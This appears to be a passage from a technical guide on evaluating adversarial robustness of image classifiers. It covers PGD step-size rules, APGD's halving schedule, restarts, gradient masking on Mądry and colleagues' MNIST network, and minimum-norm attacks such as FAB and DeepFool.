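Mądry and colleagues used T = 100 steps of size α = 2.5ε/T, for a total length of 2.5ε. The ball is 2ε across, so the search can reach the surface from any starting point with some length left to move along it.

That arithmetic assumes the steps all point in roughly the same direction. If each gradient direction is instead unrelated to the previous ones, the steps are almost perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions, so by Pythagoras' theorem T steps of size α move the search only about α√T. Covering one radius then requires α = ε/√T, and doubling that leaves a margin.

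Real gradients fall somewhere in between. If every pair of steps has cosine c, the distance from the start is

$$\alpha\sqrt{T + T(T-1)\,c}$$

Under the 2.5ε/T rule and with many steps, this distance is about 2.5ε√c, so the search gets from the centre to the surface if c is above 0.16. If c is zero, the distance is 2.5ε/√T, which is a quarter of the radius for T = 100 and 8% of it for T = 1,000. Raising T under this rule to strengthen the attack also shortens every step.

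Croce and Hein chose the step size α by running 150 steps of PGD with α = ε/t for t = 1, 2, 4, 10, 25 and 75, on several models and at several radii, and keeping the value that worked best on average. For ℓ2 this was ε/4, which was best or nearly best on all the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models they plotted. For ℓ∞ it was ε/10. With 150 steps, the two formulas give about ε/60 and ε/12, so Croce and Hein tested values close to both.

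For a radius of 4.5 and 100 steps, the three rules give very different attacks:

| Rule | Step size | Total length of 100 steps | Steps from centre to surface, same direction | Steps from centre to surface, unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5ε/T | 0.1125 | 11.25 | 40 | 1,600 |
| ε/√T | 0.45 | 45 | 10 | 100 |
| ε/4 | 1.125 | 112.5 | 4 | 16 |

### What a tenfold difference does

A uniform random start is already close to the surface, so most of the travelling is around the ball, not outwards. It is also nearly perpendicular to whatever direction the attack needs. Take the easiest case, in which the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. Let s be the share of the greatest possible gain that the search has achieved, with s = 0 at the start. A short step followed by projection raises s by about (α/ε)(1 − s²), and after t steps

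$$s = \tanh(\alpha t/\varepsilon)$$

In a ball of radius 4.5, the search takes about 74 steps of 0.1125 to reach 95% of the gain, or eight steps of 1.125. The 2.5ε/T rule reaches 98.7% for any T, which is good enough here. But this loss is very simple, and on one whose gradient often changes direction, the smaller step can leave the search close to where it started.

Large steps have the opposite problem, because they can jump over a peak. Suppose that the highest loss is on the surface of the ball, where the gradient points straight outwards, and that the search sits a small angle φ to one side of it, as seen from the original image. If the peak is rounded, the gradient at that point leans back towards the top by some angle cφ. A step of length kε, followed by projection, changes φ to

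$$\varphi' = \varphi\,\frac{1 - kc}{1 + k}$$

The angle shrinks only if c is below 1 + 2/k, which is 81 for steps of 0.025ε, 9 for steps of ε/4, and 2 for steps of 2ε. If the peak is sharper than this, each step lands further away on the opposite side, and the search ends up moving back and forth across the peak. But when c is close to zero, a larger step reaches the peak sooner, and even a step of 2ε, the ball's diameter, does no harm.

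Step size seems to matter little for models trained for ℓ2 robustness, at least at the customary radii. Croce and Hein attacked five such CIFAR-10 models at radius 0.5 and one ImageNet model at radius 3, using 100 steps from each of five starts. They tried step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, with and without momentum, for each of three losses. The choice of step size changed robust accuracy by at most 0.21 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 models and 0.4 points, or four images out of 1,000, on the ImageNet model. They did not try a step size as small as 2.5ε/100.

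Some of the ℓ∞ models they tested were far more sensitive to step size. For one CIFAR-10 defence attacked with the DLR loss, robust accuracy was 61.40% with steps of ε/10, 53.79% with ε/4 and 38.23% with 2ε. For another, attacked with cross-entropy, it was 5.96% with ε/4 and 17.23% with 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that defences like the first distort the loss so badly that ordinary gradient ascent fails, and that PGD with a step of 2ε does better because it amounts to an "informed random search". If the largest step in the grid lowers robust accuracy much more than the others do, there is therefore reason to suspect that the model's gradients are unreliable.

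### Steps that shrink during the run

A search that starts with long steps and ends with short ones can cross the ℓ2 ball and still converge. The best-known method for this is Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein designed so that the evaluator chooses only the number of steps.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full diameter of the ball. From a start perpendicular to the gradient, a single such step already achieves 89% of the possible gain on a loss with constant gradient. Each later step adds momentum. If P is the projection onto the allowed images and g the gradient at xᵗ, the update is

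$$z = P\!\left(x^t + \alpha_t\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right), \qquad x^{t+1} = P\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big)$$

The last term is the image's actual change in the previous iteration, after projection. APGD's momentum therefore excludes any movement that projection removed, whereas an ordinary optimiser's momentum can include it.

The algorithm reconsiders the step size only at checkpoints, which come at fixed fractions of the run. The first comes after 22% of the steps. Each interval after that is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each of them APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

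1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size was not halved at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The first condition detects a search that keeps overshooting. It would miss a search that raises the loss three times, lowers it once and then repeats the same four steps, since exactly 75% of those steps raise the loss. The second condition detects this because the best loss stays the same. It also gives a newly halved step size one full interval to improve the best loss.

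After halving the step size, APGD restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. Shorter steps search a smaller neighbourhood, so it makes sense to search around the best candidate. As with plain PGD, the evaluator should separately save the image with the lowest margin.

If the attack halves its step size at every checkpoint, a run of 100 steps at radius 4.5 starts with 22 steps of length 9 and continues with 19 of 4.5, 16 of 2.25 and 13 of 1.125. The last step has length 0.035. The run therefore includes steps equal or close to every fixed step size in the table above. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) uses the same halving rule but steps in a direction that combines the current gradient with earlier ones.

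Other attacks shrink the step on a timetable, whether or not the search is making progress. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes two timetables for ℓ∞ attacks of 100 steps. GAMA-PGD starts at 2ε and divides the step by ten at steps 60 and 85. The MD attack uses cosine decay in two stages of 50 steps. Within a stage of S steps, the step size is approximately

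$$\alpha_t = \varepsilon\,\big(1 + \cos(\pi t/S)\big)$$

Under cosine decay, the step size falls from 2ε to zero, slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. About a quarter of the steps are shorter than ε/4. The second stage starts again at 2ε, which may let the search leave the peak it has just reached. Cosine decay is easy to add to existing PGD code. Its main weakness is that it may shorten the step while long steps are still helping.

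APGD's advantage over a well-chosen fixed step depends on the model. On 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, APGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR. PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest, reduced it to 54.84% and 50.47%. On the five ℓ2 models for CIFAR-10, APGD was always within 0.05 points of the best fixed step, so its main benefit there is avoiding the search for that step.

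*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) keeps APGD's step-size rule but changes the loss during the run. Variant A uses cross-entropy for the gradient that APGD computes before its main loop, and DLR from then on. Since the first step is 2ε long, that gradient largely determines which part of the ball the attack searches. Variant A+ adds a few early steps that push the image away from an unlikely class, the one with the tenth-highest score, before switching to ordinary DLR. Variant B starts with DLR and continues with cross-entropy.

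They compared these variants with targeted APGD, a stronger and slower attack that runs separately against several rival classes. The results for three CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ2 robustness, at a radius of about 0.5, were as follows:

| Accuracy before attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Variant A | Variant A+ | Variant B | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.16% | 84.45% | 83.86% | 83.68% | 83.65% | 84.06% | 83.63% |
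| 95.54% | 85.63% | 85.20% | 84.96% | 84.89% | 85.30% | 84.85% |
| 94.73% | not given | 80.88% | 80.61% | 80.56% | not given | 80.53% |

Variant A+ came within 0.04 points of the targeted attack on all three models. It took about an eighth as long on the first two (288 seconds against 2,339 on the smaller network) and about half as long on the third, where the untargeted attacks had five restarts. The order of the losses matters, since variant B was weaker than plain DLR on both models with figures. The gains over DLR are at most a third of a point, but they take almost no extra computation.

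### When a fixed step goes round in circles

A search that steps back and forth across a peak may return to exactly the same image. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that ℓ∞ attacks with a fixed step often do this when they fail. Their version of PGD stores a short fingerprint of every perturbation and stops when one repeats. Plain PGD computes each image from the previous one alone, so after a repeat it can only cycle through the same images, and if none of them was adversarial, more steps will not find an adversarial one.

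They tested 12 robust models with steps of ε/4 and a limit of 1,000 steps, which they describe as the long-standing recommendation. Stopping at the first repeat saved between 42% and 96% of the steps on ten of the models and less than 2% on the other two, without changing any model's robust accuracy. Cycles of two images were common, and longer cycles appeared more often on the small CIFAR images than on ImageNet. Successful attacks usually succeeded within about three steps.

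Like a sign-step attack, an ℓ2 attack will repeat itself forever if it returns to exactly the same image with the same step size, provided it uses no randomness and remembers nothing from earlier steps. But exact repeats are rarer with ℓ2 steps. Sign steps of ε/4 from the original image change each pixel by a multiple of ε/4, so apart from clipping, a pixel's total change can take only nine values. A normalised ℓ2 step changes each pixel by a different real number, so the search can alternate between two small regions without ever reaching the same point twice. On many graphics processors, even two gradients computed at the same image can differ in the last digits.

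One could instead stop when the image comes within, say, 0.001ε of an earlier position. This no longer proves that the run will fail, because a slow drift may still carry the search across the decision boundary. Doldo and colleagues did not test ℓ2 attacks, so for these it seems wiser to halve the step or restart after a near-repeat than to give up on the image. Even an exact repeat of the image does not prove that the run will fail for APGD and cosine decay, where the step size changes, or for any attack with momentum, unless the code compares the whole state of the search. An exact cycle proves only that this run will fail, and another start or a shorter step may find an adversarial example for the same image.

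Random step sizes can also break a cycle. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) multiplies each pixel's step by its own random factor between 0 and 2, redrawn every round. Against the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues under an ℓ∞ limit, this lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 45.92% with 20 steps, but only from 45.29% to 45.20% with 100. The method is less attractive for ℓ2 because these random factors turn the step about 30 degrees away from the gradient. After rescaling to length α, the step therefore achieves only 87% of the gain of a step along the gradient.

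Doldo and colleagues also argue that PGD with a fixed step often beats APGD, as it did on five of their seven CIFAR models. But their APGD runs probably had a fault, so the comparison is weak evidence for keeping the simpler attack. For one of those five models, they report an accuracy of 69.35% under APGD, while Croce and Hein measured 61.47% on the same model with the same loss, radius, number of steps and number of starts.

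### More steps or more starts

With a fixed step size, extra steps soon stop helping the attack. When Doldo and colleagues doubled the step limit from 500 to 1,000 on the seven CIFAR models, accuracy fell by at most 0.09 points, and on four models it did not fall. The largest drops were on the two models where PGD rarely cycled, as one would expect.

Restarts can make an attack slightly stronger without more computation. On the model just mentioned, one run of 1,000 steps of size ε/4 left 62.01% accuracy, while Croce and Hein's five runs of 100 steps of the same size left 61.86% with half the gradient computations. Doldo and colleagues gained at most 0.34 points by restarting after each detected cycle within a fixed total of 500 steps.

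Lengthening runs that are too short uses computation more efficiently than restarting them. In the experiments of Chiang and colleagues, PGD reduced accuracy to 47.04% after 20 steps and 45.29% after 100. Ten starts of 20 steps each reduced it to 45.21%, only 0.08 points lower than the 100-step run, with twice the computation. In the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, 20 starts of 40 steps lowered accuracy further than one start of 100, but used eight times as much computation.

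For ℓ2, the fullest record of what restarts achieve comes from Croce and Hein, who ran PGD on cross-entropy with 150 steps of ε/4 on 500 images:

| Model | Radius | 1 start | 10 starts | 100 starts | Lowest accuracy under any attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for ℓ2 | 2 | 68.8% | 68.0% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| MNIST, trained for ℓ∞ | 3 | 59.8% | 29.6% | 13.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ2 | 0.5 | 49.6% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 47.8% |
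| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ2 | 1.25 | 34.2% | 31.6% | 31.2% | 11.4% |

In the second row, accuracy was still falling steeply after 15,000 steps per image. The network is the public MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, whose own ℓ2 attack had failed on it with much smaller steps relative to the radius. Larger steps and many restarts helped but did not make PGD reliable on this model.

The last row is more worrying because the figure hardly changed between 10 and 100 starts, yet was still almost 20 points too high. A stable result shows only that this attack has reached its limit.

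The second row also shows that some images break on almost any run while others need dozens. If every image had the same 59.8% chance of surviving a run, only 0.6% would survive ten runs, but 29.6% did. If a run breaks an image with probability q, about 3/q runs are needed for a 95% chance of success. A hundred failures in a row therefore suggest that q is below 3%, though it may still be above zero.

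### A procedure for tuning

The following order puts the cheap checks first. The numbers in it are reasonable starting points, not standards.

1. Pick a few hundred images that the model classifies correctly, and fix one random start for each, so that every setting faces the same task.
2. Run 100 steps with fixed step sizes of ε/40, ε/10, ε/4, ε and 2ε, and run APGD with 100 steps beside them. If the smallest or largest step wins, extend the grid in that direction.
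3. Take the best one or two settings and double the number of steps until another doubling breaks no more images. Keep the step size fixed while doing this, or use a schedule that still begins with long steps.
4. Check the average of the lowest margins too. If it is still falling, the search is still making progress, even when the accuracy has stopped changing.
5. Only then add restarts, and spend them on the images that have survived. Go from 1 to 10 starts, and on to 100 if the tenth still breaks new images.
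6. Repeat at least the grid at every radius in the claim, since a longer path through the ball gives the gradient more room to turn.

In the third step, APGD needs a separate run for each budget because its checkpoints depend on the total number of steps. For example, the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run are not equivalent to a 100-step attack, because they contain no checkpoint and the step size stays at 2ε. With fixed-step PGD, a single long run gives the result for every shorter length.

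A fair comparison between settings gives each the same number of gradient computations per image, which is the number of steps times the number of starts. With a budget of 1,000, one could compare one start of 1,000 steps, five of 200, ten of 100 and fifty of 20. An attack that runs separately against nine rival classes has a ninth of the budget for each. Stopping early once the attack succeeds on an image is fine as long as every setting does it.

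Comparing the settings image by image is also useful, because a setting that breaks fewer images overall may break some that the best setting misses.

An evaluator can tune the attack on the test images without harming the robustness estimate, because an adversarial example is valid however it was found. In most of machine learning, tuning on the test images would be a mistake, because the chosen setting may have succeeded by luck. Every image broken during tuning should count as broken in the final result, even if the evaluator later dropped the setting that broke it.

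## Why the search fails more often as the radius grows

Tuning an attack helps only if the gradient guides the search toward adversarial examples. On some models it doesn't, and robustness is then overestimated by an amount that often grows with the radius. The best-documented case is the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which seemed to withstand ℓ2 perturbations large enough to turn one digit into another.

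### A network that seemed robust at 4.5

Mądry and colleagues trained this network with PGD under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. The first version of their paper, from June 2017, reports no ℓ2 attacks on it, but includes the conjecture that no attack relying on gradients of the loss will find much higher peaks than PGD does. They had found nearly the same final losses across up to about 100,000 restarts, but had searched only inside ℓ∞ balls.

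Mądry and colleagues later added an ℓ2 test, in which PGD found few adversarial examples even at a radius of 4.5. In the 2019 version of the paper, they write that the network is unlikely to be that robust, because perturbations of that size would change the true label of the image. They print some examples with perturbations of ℓ2 norm at most 4, including a 9 that the network classifies as a 4, and expect people to misread them too.

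Simple geometry supports the doubt. Suppose two images of different digits differ in 81 pixels, each black in one image and white in the other. The images are √81 = 9 apart, so the picture halfway between them is 4.5 from both. The network can give that picture only one class, so it cannot be robust at radius 4.5 on both originals. A 4 and a 9 written in a similar hand may well be closer together than these two images.

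Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the public copy of the network in ten ways. For each attack they report the median ℓ2 distance of the adversarial examples, counting failures as infinite distances. An iterative gradient attack, essentially PGD, gave a median of 4.8. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class, gave 1.4. On an ordinary network the two attacks gave 1.1 and 1.2, so the gradient attack was not weak in general. Schott and colleagues also note that the ℓ2 curve Mądry and colleagues had published implied a median above 5.

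Another of their results limits the network's ℓ2 robustness without using an ℓ2 attack. They looked for the smallest number of pixels that an attacker has to change, and the median for this network was four. Accuracy was 0% when the attacker could change 12 pixels. No pixel can change by more than 1, so changing four pixels gives an ℓ2 norm of at most 2, and changing 12 gives at most √12, or about 3.5. Robust accuracy is therefore at most about half at radius 2 and about zero at 3.5, even though PGD had mostly failed at the larger radius of 4.5.

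Mądry and colleagues accepted the correction. They cite Schott and colleagues, and Bai Li and colleagues' work on a second-order attack, for the finding that PGD overestimates the network's ℓ2 robustness. They also ran the Boundary Attack themselves and found the network much more fragile than it had appeared under PGD, though still more robust than an ordinary one.

Croce and Hein later compared their own attack, FAB, with PGD and three other attacks. FAB follows the decision boundary towards the original image. DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, the Carlini–Wagner attack balances distance against the logit margin, and a linear-region attack searches the regions where the network is linear. The table gives accuracy on 500 images under each attack. The last two columns are for an MNIST network trained against ℓ2 attacks, which serves as a control.

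| Attack | ℓ∞-trained, ε = 2 | ℓ2-trained, ε = 2 | ℓ2-trained, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 91.6% | 79.0% | 54.2% |
| PGD, 1 start | 77.8% | 68.8% | 17.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 64.4% | 70.6% | 17.2% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 57.8% | 67.6% | 10.2% |
| FAB, 1 start | 15.6% | 69.8% | 18.6% |
| Linear-region attack | 3.2% | 68.0% | 11.2% |
| FAB, 100 starts | 0.2% | 67.8% | 11.0% |

At radius 2, all the attacks except DeepFool agree to within about three points on the control network, and PGD with 100 starts is slightly the strongest. On the ℓ∞-trained network, accuracy ranges from 0.2% to 91.6% depending on the attack. An evaluator who had run only PGD would have judged the two networks similarly robust, although robust accuracy is about 68% for the control network and about zero for the ℓ∞-trained one.

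FAB reduced robust accuracy to 0.0% at radius 2.5, so robust accuracy on those images is also zero at 4.5. The perturbations FAB found had an average length of 1.12, compared with 1.00 for an ordinarily trained MNIST network, so the ℓ∞ training added little ℓ2 robustness. FAB also uses gradients, but of logit differences rather than the cross-entropy loss. The conjecture that PGD is about as good as any gradient-based attack therefore fails for this network when extended to ℓ2.

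### Filters that ignore small changes

The suspected reason is in the network's first layer. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights, they found that the network used only three of its 32 first-layer filters, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time. For a pixel of value v it computes

$$h(v) = \max(0,\ \alpha v - \beta), \qquad h'(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & v < \beta/\alpha \\ \alpha & v > \beta/\alpha \end{cases}$$

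If α is positive, the output is zero until the pixel reaches the threshold β/α. A second network, trained the same way from different random weights, learned the same kind of filters.

The appendix that describes the filters gives no values for α and β, but other results suggest where a threshold lies. A filter ignores every change of up to 0.3 to a black pixel only if its threshold is at least 0.3. The threshold is probably not much higher, because the network's ℓ∞ robustness falls sharply just beyond 0.3. Croce and Hein measured 87.6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, 64.7% at 0.325 and 13.8% at 0.35. Mądry and colleagues also suspect that the thresholds are tuned to the exact limit used in training.

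With a threshold of 0.3, how much of an ℓ2 perturbation passes the filters depends heavily on how the attacker distributes it. Spread evenly over all 784 pixels, a perturbation of length 4.5 changes each by 4.5/28 = 0.16, and on a black background the filters block all of it. Concentrated on 81 pixels, a perturbation of the same length changes each by 0.5, well over the threshold. At radius ε, an attacker can raise up to (ε/0.3)² black pixels to the threshold, which is 11 pixels at radius 1, 44 at radius 2 and 225 at radius 4.5.

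PGD has trouble finding the concentrated change. Raising a background pixel from 0 to 0.5 would increase the loss, but the loss stays flat until the pixel reaches 0.3. Below that threshold the derivative is exactly zero, so a black pixel's entry in the gradient is zero and remains zero after normalising. Each step therefore changes only pixels where some filter is already active, mostly in the digit's own strokes.

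A random start can help by pushing some background pixels over the threshold before the first gradient. The entries of a uniform random start roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation ε/28. On an entirely black image, it lifts about 24 pixels above 0.3 at radius 4.5 and about two at radius 3. At radius 2, only about one start in a hundred lifts any. This fits Croce and Hein's figures, where going from 1 to 100 starts lowered accuracy by 46.4 points at radius 3 but by only 2.4 points at radius 1. Lifting black pixels can't be the whole explanation, because restarts already lowered accuracy by 20 points at radius 2. The grey pixels at the edges of strokes start closer to the threshold and may account for some of that drop, though nobody seems to have tested this.

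There is more direct evidence that the gradient is the problem. Schott and colleagues repeated their gradient attacks with numerical estimates of the gradient, made by changing each pixel slightly and measuring the effect on the output. They tried changes of several sizes. A change large enough to cross the threshold affects the output even where the derivative is zero. With these estimates, the median distance fell from 4.8 to 3.4 for the iterative attack and from 9.0 to 5.1 for DeepFool. But the estimates barely helped at radius 1.5, where the iterative attack left 88% accuracy with or without them. On the ordinary network, they brought no improvement.

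Thresholding also seems able to produce ℓ∞ robustness without ℓ2 robustness. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that rounding them to 0 or 1 before passing them to an ordinary network gives ℓ∞ robustness similar to that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Schott and colleagues tested a network of this kind. Its median ℓ∞ distance was 0.34, the same as for the adversarially trained network, but its median ℓ2 distance was 0.9, below the 1.1 of an undefended network.

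Mądry and colleagues tried to build the learned features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled it on every test image. The thresholds may therefore be only part of what makes the trained network robust in ℓ∞. Mądry and colleagues say only that the filters are "potentially" the reason ℓ2 PGD fails, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

Adding ℓ2 attacks to the training does not always fix the problem. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained an MNIST network on gradient-based ℓ1 (sum of absolute changes), ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. The network learned to resist the ℓ∞ attacks but only appeared to resist the other two, and gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that MNIST networks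 trained on several norms at once showed the same pattern and often had masked gradients. So an evaluator cannot assume that ℓ2 PGD will measure robustness correctly, even for a network trained against it.

### More images to miss, or a worse search

The error in a robust accuracy figure can grow with the radius even if the search gets no worse. Let V(ε) be the share of test images that have an adversarial example within ε, leaving out those the model already gets wrong. Let m(ε) be the fraction of these breakable images that the attack misses. Then

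$$\text{reported accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy} = V(\varepsilon)\, m(\varepsilon)$$

The share of breakable images, V, can only rise as the radius grows. An attack that misses half of them overstates robust accuracy by one percentage point when V is 2% and by 45 points when V is 90%. A small error at a small radius therefore does not show that the attack is good.

Croce and Hein's figures allow a rough estimate of m. The table below compares accuracy under PGD with 100 starts to the lowest accuracy that any attack reached. V comes from that lowest accuracy and the model's accuracy on the unaltered test set. Accuracy on the unaltered test set was 98.5% for the MNIST network and 79.4% for a CIFAR-10 network, also trained against ℓ∞ attacks. If the strongest attack missed some images too, the values in the last column are too low.

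| Model | Radius | PGD, 100 starts | Lowest accuracy | Difference in points | Breakable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 1 | 89.8% | 65.4% | 24.4 | 74% |
| | 1.5 | 77.0% | 12.2% | 64.8 | 75% |
| | 2 | 57.8% | 0.2% | 57.6 | 59% |
| | 2.5 | 36.4% | 0.0% | 36.4 | 37% |
| | 3 | 13.4% | 0.0% | 13.4 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 0.25 | 64.4% | 64.4% | 0.0 | 0% |
| | 0.5 | 48.0% | 48.0% | 0.0 | 0% |
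| | 0.75 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 4.4 | 9% |
| | 1 | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.4 | 21% |
| | 1.25 | 33.2% | 11.2% | 22.0 | 32% |

On MNIST, the search already missed about three quarters of the breakable images at radius 1. The difference in accuracy rose sharply between 1 and 1.5 because many more images became breakable. Beyond that radius the search improved, probably because a ball much larger than the distance to the nearest mistake contains many mistakes, some of them easy to reach. The search improved much more slowly with a single start.

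On CIFAR-10, PGD's search itself got worse as the radius grew. At radius 0.5 it missed none of the images that another attack broke, but at 1.25 it missed about a third of the breakable images. Comparing PGD with a stronger attack only at the customary radius of 0.5 would therefore not have revealed that its results at 1.25 were unreliable.

### The plateau on CIFAR-10

Between radius 1 and 1.25, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell by only 0.6 points under PGD, but from 21.4% to 11.2% under FAB. ℓ∞ training does not seem to explain this plateau as it does on MNIST, because Croce and Hein found almost the same plateau on a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks. There, PGD with 100 starts left 33.0% accuracy at radius 1 and 31.2% at 1.25, while FAB left 21.0% and 11.4%. Their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network also showed a gap, though a smaller one, at radius 0.4, with 15.4% accuracy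 under PGD and 8.0% under FAB.

Croce and Hein attribute FAB's advantage on models that mask their gradients to its using the gradient's direction but not its length. This cannot be the full explanation for ℓ2, because their PGD took normalised steps and so also ignored the length. The explanation holds only if saturation of the cross-entropy loss, the only loss they used for PGD in these experiments, had reduced the gradient to zero or made its direction unreliable.

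Saturation would also explain why the search fails more often at larger radii. Suppose that moving a distance of 1 can lower an image's margin by at most G. An image with margin m then has no adversarial example closer than m/G. At a small radius, only images with small margins can have adversarial examples, and their cross-entropy gradients are reliable. As the radius grows, images with larger margins can have them too, and the gradient is least reliable on these images. Accuracy under PGD would then level off at the share of images on which PGD cannot get started, however large the radius.

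Two further results fit this account. On the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD also stalled under the ℓ1 norm, leaving accuracy at 33.9%, 33.1% and 32.8% for three increasing radii. It stalled at nearly the same level in ℓ2, as expected if the same third of the images had no usable gradient. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on logits, did about as well as FAB on both adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, reducing accuracy to 12.0% and 11.4% at radius 1.25.

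This explanation is still an inference, because the Carlini–Wagner attack differs from PGD in more than its loss. It ran for up to 10,000 iterations in each of 40 search rounds, while PGD took 150 steps from each of 100 starts. A cleaner test would be to rerun PGD on the same networks with a margin loss and see whether the plateau disappears. Saturation cannot be the main problem on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, where the Carlini–Wagner attack left 64.4% accuracy at radius 2 and DeepFool, which also uses logits, left 91.6%.

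Large radii do not cause trouble on every model. Croce and Hein also attacked two 50-layer networks trained on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On the ℓ2-trained network at radius 6, PGD left 9.6% accuracy and FAB left 11.6%. On the ℓ∞-trained network at radius 5, PGD left 2.8% and FAB left 3.2%. PGD was slightly stronger at every radius they tested on these networks, even though the largest radii were well above the customary 3 and little accuracy remained.

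### What else gets harder with distance

Some difficulties come with distance itself and need no thresholds or saturation. If the gradient changes by at most H for each unit of distance, then for a perturbation v

$$\big|\,L(x+v) - L(x) - g \cdot v\,\big| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} H\, \|v\|_2^2$$

The gain predicted from the gradient is at most ‖g‖₂ε, while the error can be as large as Hε²/2, so the ratio of possible error to predicted gain grows in proportion to ε. Networks made of linear patches do not strictly satisfy the smoothness assumption behind this bound, because their gradient jumps between patches, but a longer perturbation also crosses more patches.

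In their ℓ∞ experiments, Mądry and colleagues found that larger adversarial perturbations aligned less with the gradient at the original image, and some even pointed partly against it. This mismatch weakens single-step attacks most. On the ordinary MNIST network of Schott and colleagues, accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 was 48% after one gradient step and 13% under the iterative attack. PGD avoids much of the problem by recomputing the gradient after each step.

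Local maxima are another obstacle. Mądry and colleagues found many peaks in the loss, about as far apart as random points in the ball, with lower loss on the straight line between them. At the radii they studied, the peaks were almost equally high, so it hardly mattered which one PGD reached. They studied ℓ∞ balls, however, and the large effect of restarts on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network at radius 3 suggests that the finding may not hold in a large ℓ2 ball.

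On the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network at radius 1.25, increasing the number of random starts from 1 to 100 gained only 1.4 points, while FAB found adversarial examples for another 22% of the images. Local maxima could explain this only if the useful peaks were very rarely within reach of a random start. This is possible in principle, because doubling the radius of a d-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 2^d, or 2^3,072 for CIFAR-10. But the growth in volume exaggerates the difficulty, since a search that follows the gradient can reach a peak from far away.

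The limits on pixel values also restrict the attack more as the radius grows. Suppose the loss depends equally on 16 black pixels and only weakly on the rest. At radius 2, the best perturbation raises each of the 16 by 0.5. At radius 4.5, it would raise each by 1.125, but a pixel can rise by at most 1. Turning all 16 white gives a perturbation of length 4, so the attacker must spread the remaining √(4.5² − 4²) = 2.06 over pixels whose gradients were too small to matter before. Even with a projection that uses the full radius, the search may need many more steps to find the next useful pixels.

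None of these experiments measures how much the box contributes to PGD's failures. It is probably a minor cause on MNIST, because PGD did as well as FAB on the ℓ2-trained network even at radius 3, using the same black-background images.

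## Checking with attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

PGD tries to increase the loss within a ball that the evaluator fixes in advance. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes, and then for the point on it nearest to the original image. Because the search isn't confined to a ball, it may leave the claimed radius, cross the boundary further out and come back. It can therefore find adversarial examples that PGD misses, so it is a useful additional check.

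For each image, the attack returns the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation it found. The share of images on which that length exceeds ε is an upper bound on robust accuracy at ε, so one run gives a curve of upper bounds across all values of ε. Images that the model misclassifies without any perturbation count as length 0, and images on which the attack found no adversarial perturbation count as infinite length.

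PGD needs a separate run for each radius. To measure robustness at five radii on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Croce and Hein needed 31,900 seconds for PGD with 100 starts, 12,093 for FAB with 100 starts and 1,209 for FAB with 10. PGD can save time by skipping images it already broke at a smaller radius, but they say FAB with 10 starts would still be much faster.

Comparing models over the whole curve can also change their ranking. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by ℓ2 robust accuracy at a range of radii, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. One model trained against three norms at once was well behind an ℓ∞-trained model at radius 0.5 but ahead of it at larger radii.

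### DeepFool steps to the linearised boundary

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced the simplest of these attacks. It treats the network as linear around the current image, which gives a simple formula for the distance to each boundary. For a rival class k, let m_k = z_y − z_k be its deficit and w_k = ∇z_k − ∇z_y the direction that reduces that deficit fastest.

1. Compute m_k and w_k for every rival.
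2. Choose the rival l with the smallest distance m_k/‖w_k‖₂.
3. Move the image by

$$r = \frac{m_l}{\|w_l\|_2^2}\, w_l$$

4. Stop if the model now errs. Otherwise, repeat from the new image.

At the end, DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps tend to land on the boundary without crossing it.

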